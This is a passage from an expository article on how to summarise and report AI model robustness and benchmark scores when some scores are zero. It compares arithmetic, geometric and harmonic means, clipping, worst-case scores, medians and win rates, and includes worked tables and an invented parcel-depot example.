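All three means rank them in alphabetical order. The next table shows what happens when only P's third score falls.

| P's third score | P's arithmetic rank | P's geometric rank | P's harmonic rank | ρ, arithmetic and harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 |
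| 0.30 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 |

The means already give different rankings when P's lowest score is 0.40, well above zero. When that score is 0.10 or lower, P ranks last by both the geometric and the harmonic mean, although it scores highest under the first two conditions.

Changing one real score has a similar effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads ATLAS at the shorter text lengths. If its score for realistic questions were zero instead of 73.4, the model would rank 17th by arithmetic mean and last by harmonic mean. Yet ρ between the two rankings would still be about 0.96, which many readers would take as evidence that the choice of mean hardly matters.

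### The case for the geometric mean

The strongest argument for the geometric mean applies to scores that are ratios to a reference. Computer benchmarks often divide each system's running time by that of a reference machine. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them.

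Suppose system A takes 2 seconds on one program and 10 on another, while system B takes 4 and 6. Lower times are better, and either system can serve as the reference.

| Reference | Arithmetic: A | Arithmetic: B | Geometric: A | Geometric: B | Harmonic: A | Harmonic: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.30 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| B | 1.08 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |

By arithmetic mean, whichever system is the reference wins. By harmonic mean, it loses. The geometric mean ranks A first in both cases, because

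geometric mean of (xᵢ/rᵢ) = (geometric mean of xᵢ) / (geometric mean of rᵢ).

Changing the reference divides every system's geometric mean by the same number, so the order stays the same. With any other power mean, a suitable reference can give one test so much weight that it alone determines the ranking.

Yang and Armour choose the geometric mean for a related reason. Adding items or attempts to a set of tasks would multiply every configuration's energy use on that set by the same factor, which could change a ranking by total energy but not one by geometric mean.

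A ranking that never changes with the reference can still be the wrong one for a particular user. The geometric mean ranks system A above system B, but someone who runs each program once needs 12 seconds in total with A and 10 with B, so B is the better choice for them.

### Where the argument stops

A robustness score is already a share of successes, such as the 40% of inputs a model gets right in fog. It doesn't depend on any other model, so under each mean the ranking depends only on the models' own scores. The argument about reference models therefore gives no reason to prefer the geometric mean for ordinary robustness scores. It does apply when an evaluator divides each score by a reference model's score, as in the competitiveness ratio for image classifiers.

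Even for ratios, the argument helps little once a tested model scores zero. The model's ratio is then zero whatever the reference, so it still ties with every other model that has a zero.

Dividing by a very low score causes a different problem, because the ratio can become huge. Yang and Armour found that energy use per correct answer on a set of competition mathematics problems ranged from 0.54 to 815 watt-hours. The highest figures came from configurations with almost no correct answers. When they excluded configurations below 5% accuracy, the maximum fell to 50 watt-hours. For their main comparison, they report accuracy and energy separately.

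A common fix is to clip the ratios, replacing any outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) do this in *fev-bench*, which compares forecasting models on 100 tasks. They divide each model's error on a task by the error of a simple baseline that repeats the value from the previous season. They clip this ratio to between 0.01 and 100, take the geometric mean over all tasks, and subtract that mean from one to get a "skill score". A skill score of 0.47 means that the model's error is typically 47% lower than the baseline's.

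Shchur and colleagues note that the ranking is independent of the baseline only if every ratio stays within the clipping limits. Suppose model A has errors of 0.001 and 0.5 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 0.02 and 0.1. Without clipping, A has the lower geometric mean whatever the baseline.

| Baseline's errors | A's ratios | B's ratios | A's skill score | B's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
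| 1 and 1 | 0.001 (clipped to 0.01), 0.5 | 0.02, 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 and 1 | 0.02, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

B ranks higher with the first baseline, where clipping removes most of A's advantage on the first task, but A ranks higher with the second, where no ratio reaches the limit. The ranking changes because the lower limit is always 1% of the baseline's error. If robustness scores were divided by a specialist's accuracy, the same rule would set the lower limit at 0.9% where the specialist gets 90% right and 0.2% where it gets 20% right.

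Clipping matters less when there are many tasks. With 100 tasks, an error of zero on one task lowers the geometric mean by at most 4.5% compared with matching the baseline on that task. One task can still change the order of models with close scores. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, in second and third place, have skill scores of 0.426 and 0.422 for forecasts that include a range of possible values, and TimesFM-2.5 could close that gap by halving its error on a single task.

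Clipping also leaves open how to score a model that produces no forecast. Shchur and colleagues give it the baseline's error, and therefore a ratio of one, so a model that would have done worse than the baseline on a task gets a better score if it produces no forecast.

In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and limits for models that analyse phone and smartwatch data. They favour the geometric mean because halving one error and doubling another gives an average ratio of 1, while the arithmetic mean gives 1.25. They also test how much their results depend on the reference model and the clipping limits, the two choices that can affect the ranking when a ratio falls outside the limits.

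## How to report robustness when some scores are zero

No single mean suits every robustness table, because a zero that matters little to one user can be decisive for another. An evaluator can choose a main summary that fits the intended use and publish enough information for readers with other needs to work out their own rankings.

### Matching the summary to the question

If the conditions occur with known frequencies, the arithmetic mean weighted by those frequencies is the system's expected success rate. This assumes that the frequencies will stay the same and that all failures are equally bad. The second assumption is often wrong, since a rare condition may be where failures do the most harm. An evaluator who can estimate the harm can multiply each condition's failure rate by its frequency and by the harm per failure, then add up the results. A condition that makes up 1% of cases, but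 where each failure does 100 times as much harm as elsewhere, then gets about as much weight as all the others together.

The worst-case score is a model's success rate against an attacker who uses the single most damaging attack on every input. If the attacker can switch attacks between inputs, union accuracy is the appropriate measure, but evaluators need per-example results to calculate it. Both measures assume that the attacker knows which attack works best and that the evaluator has tested it. Neither can rank models when one attack reduces all their scores to zero.

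Some systems have to reach a minimum score under every condition, as a medical device might. For these, the report can set a pass mark for each condition and list the conditions each model failed. Someone has to be able to defend the chosen minimum. A pass mark also treats a near miss like a total failure, and chance alone produces many near misses. With a pass mark of 90% and 200 trials, a model whose true success rate is exactly 90% passes about 56% of the time, and it would pass all five of five such tests only about 5% of the time.

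An evaluator may instead want to reward balanced scores without letting one zero make the whole average zero. A geometric mean with a stated floor does this, but it treats doubling a score as equally valuable at any level, which many users would reject. The result is also hard to interpret because it isn't the success rate that any user would experience, and the ranking can depend on the floor.

### A reporting procedure

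Whatever the main summary, a report can follow the same six steps:

1. Publish the full table of scores, with the number of trials behind each one, and mark missing or crashed runs separately from zeros.
2. Count each model's zeros, and list the conditions under which every model scores zero.
3. Give the main summary and its weights.
4. Give each model's lowest few scores, or their average.
5. Rank the models again under at least one other mean and two floors, keeping the weights the same.
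6. Give the score weights, so that readers can see whether one condition decides a model's result.

*1GC-7RC* (2026), which tests AI agents on seven research tasks, uses a simple version of step 1. It reports the mean and spread of each agent's scores over repeated runs, and the share of runs that produced a valid score. Readers can then distinguish an agent that does poor work from one that often produces nothing.

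Step 5 keeps the weights fixed because changing them can reorder the models even when the type of mean stays the same. For example, giving the six categories equal weight moved the leading robot policy from first to fourth place.

### The procedure applied to an invented table

Suppose a parcel depot wants software that reads destinations from photographs of labels. There are thousands of destinations, so guessing almost never works. The depot tests four programs on 200 parcels of each difficult kind and knows how common each kind is.

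| Condition | Share of difficult parcels | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 40% | 95% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Blurred photograph | 25% | 90% | 75% | 55% | 85% |
| Torn label | 15% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Tilted camera | 10% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 85% |
| Handwriting | 8% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| Soaked label | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Program A has two zeros and the others have one each. All four score zero on soaked labels, so the depot should check whether a person can read them. If nobody can, those zeros reflect the state of the labels rather than the quality of the programs.

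A's zero on handwriting is hard to distinguish from D's 1%, which comes from two successes. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 200 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%. A program with a true rate of 1% would score zero in about 13% of tests of this size.

The depot knows how often each condition occurs, so its main summary is the weighted arithmetic mean. The next table gives the results of steps 2 to 6. Rows marked with an asterisk leave out soaked labels and, if they use weights, rescale the remaining ones. Including soaked labels with a common floor would lower all the geometric means but not change their order.

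| Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a zero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean (main summary) | 82.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 77.8 |
| Lowest score* | 0 | 20 | 30 | 1 |
| Average of lowest two* | 42.5 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| Average of lowest three* | 58.3 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 55.3 |
| Weighted geometric mean, floor of 1%* | 63.2 | 68.4 | 52.9 | 60.0 |
| Weighted geometric mean, floor of 0.1%* | 52.3 | 68.4 | 52.9 | 60.0 |
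| Score weight of handwriting in the geometric mean, floor of 0.1%* | 99% | 25% | 14% | 88% |

In the main summary, A leads D, which is second, by 4.4 points. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 1.5 to 7.3 points. A would also stay ahead if the mix of parcels changed, unless handwritten labels made up more than about 42% of the difficult parcels, in which case B would overtake it.

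B ranks first by geometric mean. A ranks second with a floor of 1% and last with a floor of 0.1%, and 200 trials are too few to tell which floor is closer to A's true success rate. A's rank changes this much because of the score weights. At the lower floor, handwriting accounts for 99% of the sensitivity of A's geometric mean, although it makes up only 8% of the difficult parcels.

These results give the depot a choice that no single mean would have shown. If staff can pick out handwritten parcels and read them by hand, A is the best program, with a success rate of 89% on the rest. None of the four programs is good enough to handle handwriting without help.

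Shchur and colleagues measure a different kind of uncertainty, how much a comparison depends on the choice of tasks. They recalculate the comparison 1,000 times, each time on 100 tasks drawn at random from their original 100, with repeats allowed. This technique, called bootstrapping, works poorly on a table with few conditions. With six, about a third of the draws would leave out handwriting, which is where A's most important failure occurs.

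### Averages and worst cases side by side

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reports an average score and a pessimistic one. The average score covers all the attacks in a test, while the pessimistic score uses only the most effective attack for each of the attacker's goals. Each score is 100 minus the average of three measures of the attacker's success. The paper recommends the pessimistic score for high-risk uses.

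In their case study, a program that detects network intrusions scored 65 on average, which the tool labels "robust", and 13 in the worst case, which it labels "not robust". One attack cut the program's accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%, while another changed no predictions. Recalculating from their results without the ineffective attack lowers the average to about 54, which changes the label to "moderately robust". An average over attacks therefore rises when the evaluator adds attacks that don't work.

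A pessimistic score also depends on good attacks. Silva and colleagues repeated the test with attacks designed mainly for images, which produced impossible entries, such as a connection in several states at once. The tool gives unrealistic attacks very little weight, so the same program scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. They warn that such a test could mislead a user into thinking the program is robust.

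Averaging the k lowest scores is a compromise between the mean and the single lowest score. It equals the lowest score when k = 1 and the arithmetic mean when k covers every condition. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this average to compare reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, with the models they were built from. Its 30 tasks test truthfulness, safety, and efficiency, meaning how well a model avoids needlessly long answers. The table shows how much worse the reasoning models did.

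| Tasks in the average | Truthfulness | Safety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.8 | −2.9 | −4.5 |
| Worst five | −6.0 | −6.5 | −10.1 |
| Worst three | −7.1 | −8.2 | −12.4 |
| Worst one | −9.6 | −11.3 | −18.7 |
| Three chosen in advance | −5.7 | −6.1 | −9.5 |

The gap in safety is almost four times as large on the worst task as on average, so the mean doesn't show where most of the harm lies. But when the worst task is picked after the test, its score is low partly by chance, and five of the ten safety tasks had only 34 to 37 prompts each. If a model's true score were 50% on each of ten tasks with 35 prompts each, its lowest observed score would average about 37%. Comparing two models cancels some of this error, since it affects both. The last row avoids the problem because experts chose those tasks before seeing any results.

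Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, recommend reporting a measure of evenness, which they call harmony, next to average accuracy. They sort a benchmark's questions into groups on which a model behaves similarly, and measure the model's accuracy in each group. Harmony is close to 1 when the groups are of similar size and the model does about equally well on all of them, and it falls when a few groups dominate the average. Across 19 language-model benchmarks, they found that removing questions from over-represented groups changed average accuracy significantly where harmony was low, but hardly at all where it was high.

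Harmony can indicate that the average is misleading, but it can't replace the average, because a model that got only 5% right in each of several equal groups would have perfect harmony. Readers also need the lowest scores, because a low harmony value doesn't show whether the model failed completely in some group or was just uneven.

### Testing at several severities

A zero at one severity doesn't show whether a model fails at the slightest disturbance or only at an extreme one. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers under 14 shifts, including snow, fog and artistic styles, at five severities each. It used an image generator that could strengthen each shift gradually.

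As pictures became more like paintings, a network called ViT went from doing better than its rivals to doing worse. With cartoon-style pictures, the ranking stayed the same at every severity. Errors increased gradually with more snow, while many cartoon-style images caused errors at about the same severity. Dünkel and colleagues therefore encourage researchers to report accuracy at several severities instead of combining the results into one metric.

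Accuracy at one severity can be a poor guide to accuracy at the next, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean images and the mildest noise, using more than 20 training methods, and for each method picked the three networks that did best at level 4. The table gives the average accuracy of these networks for four methods, all with the ResNet-50 design.

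| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 95.7% | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| Variance risk extrapolation | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

Spectral decoupling and ordinary training are almost tied at level 4 but more than 20 points apart at level 6. The exact size of that gap is uncertain, because results for ordinary training varied widely among the three networks. Still, a test that stopped at level 4 would have missed a large difference.

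Milder tests can also help distinguish programs that all score zero. All four parcel programs fail on soaked labels, but their scores might differ on damp or half-soaked ones. The added tests require more trials. If the depot instead spread its 200 trials over five severities, each score would come from 40 trials, and the upper bound on the true success rate of a program that scored zero would rise from 1.5% to about 7%.

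### Medians and win rates

A median limits the effect of a zero because it depends only on the middle of a model's scores. Over all six conditions, the parcel programs have medians of 87.5% for A, 72.5% for B, 50% for C and 82.5% for D. A's median would still be 87.5% if A read 85% of handwritten labels instead of none. The median therefore suits someone who wants to know how a model performs under typical conditions, but it can hide complete failure on almost half of the conditions tested.

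Shchur and colleagues define a model's win rate as the chance that it beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win. The win rates of the parcel programs are 75% for A, 58% for D, 42% for B and 25% for C. A's zero lowers its win rate no more than a narrow last place would. Improving from 1.5% to 19.5% on handwriting would not change A's win rate, because A would not overtake any other program.

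Shchur and colleagues name two weaknesses of win rates: they ignore the size of differences, and they change when new models join the comparison. New models can even change the order of two existing ones. Suppose the depot adds four weak programs that each read one handwritten label in 200, do worse than A and D on the first four conditions, and fail on soaked labels. A's win rate stays at 75%, but D's rises to 77%, because D beats the new programs on handwriting and A does not. D now ranks first, although A's and D's scores have not changed.

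HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests, began with win rates because its tests had different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025 one of its leaderboards adopted mean scores, partly because win rates depended on which models were compared and were sensitive to small differences in scores.

### How many tasks it takes to top a leaderboard

Win rates make a leaderboard harder for developers to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the fewest tasks a developer would have to train a model on to move it to first place. They assumed that training on a task's test questions gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else. They did this for every model on two leaderboards, and the table gives the median number of tasks.

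| Ranking rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

(Under pairwise majority, the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.)

The easiest way to raise the arithmetic mean is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement, starting with any zeros. Under the median, a task helps only if its score rises past the best rival's median. Raising the win rate requires overtaking many rivals on many tasks, so a large gain on a few tasks helps less.

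These medians describe typical models, most of which start far from the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of models that could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer was about 1% under the arithmetic mean, 0.5% under the win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. The win rate is therefore not clearly the hardest rule to game for models close to the top. Gordienko and colleagues note that their assumption favours the cheating developer, since leaked test questions may raise scores only partly and may harm performance on other tasks.

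They did not test the geometric mean, but its formula shows where a developer would start. With n equally weighted tasks and a floor of ε, raising one score from the floor to x multiplies the geometric mean by

(x/ε)^(1/n).

With 24 tasks and a floor of 0.001, raising one task's score from zero to 1% increases the geometric mean by about 10% (a factor of 10^(1/24)), while raising a score from 50% to 100% increases it by about 3% (a factor of 2^(1/24)).

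Whether the geometric mean is easier to game than the arithmetic mean depends on how much training on a task raises its score. Suppose the leader scores 60% on all 24 tasks, while a rival scores 50% on 23 of them and zero on one. If training raises a task's score to 100%, the rival must train on five tasks to catch up under the arithmetic mean and seven under the geometric mean with a floor of 0.001. But if the rival only raises its zero to 5%, the geometric mean rewards it far more, because this closes 37% of the gap in the logarithm of the geometric mean and less than 2% of the gap in the arithmetic mean.

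The parcel programs show how badly this could mislead a buyer. With a floor of 0.1%, A could move from last place to second by geometric mean if it learned to read four in 200 handwritten labels. Its developer could also let its accuracy in dim light fall from 95% to 53%, and its geometric mean would still be slightly higher than before, although the share of difficult parcels it reads correctly would drop from 82% to 66%.
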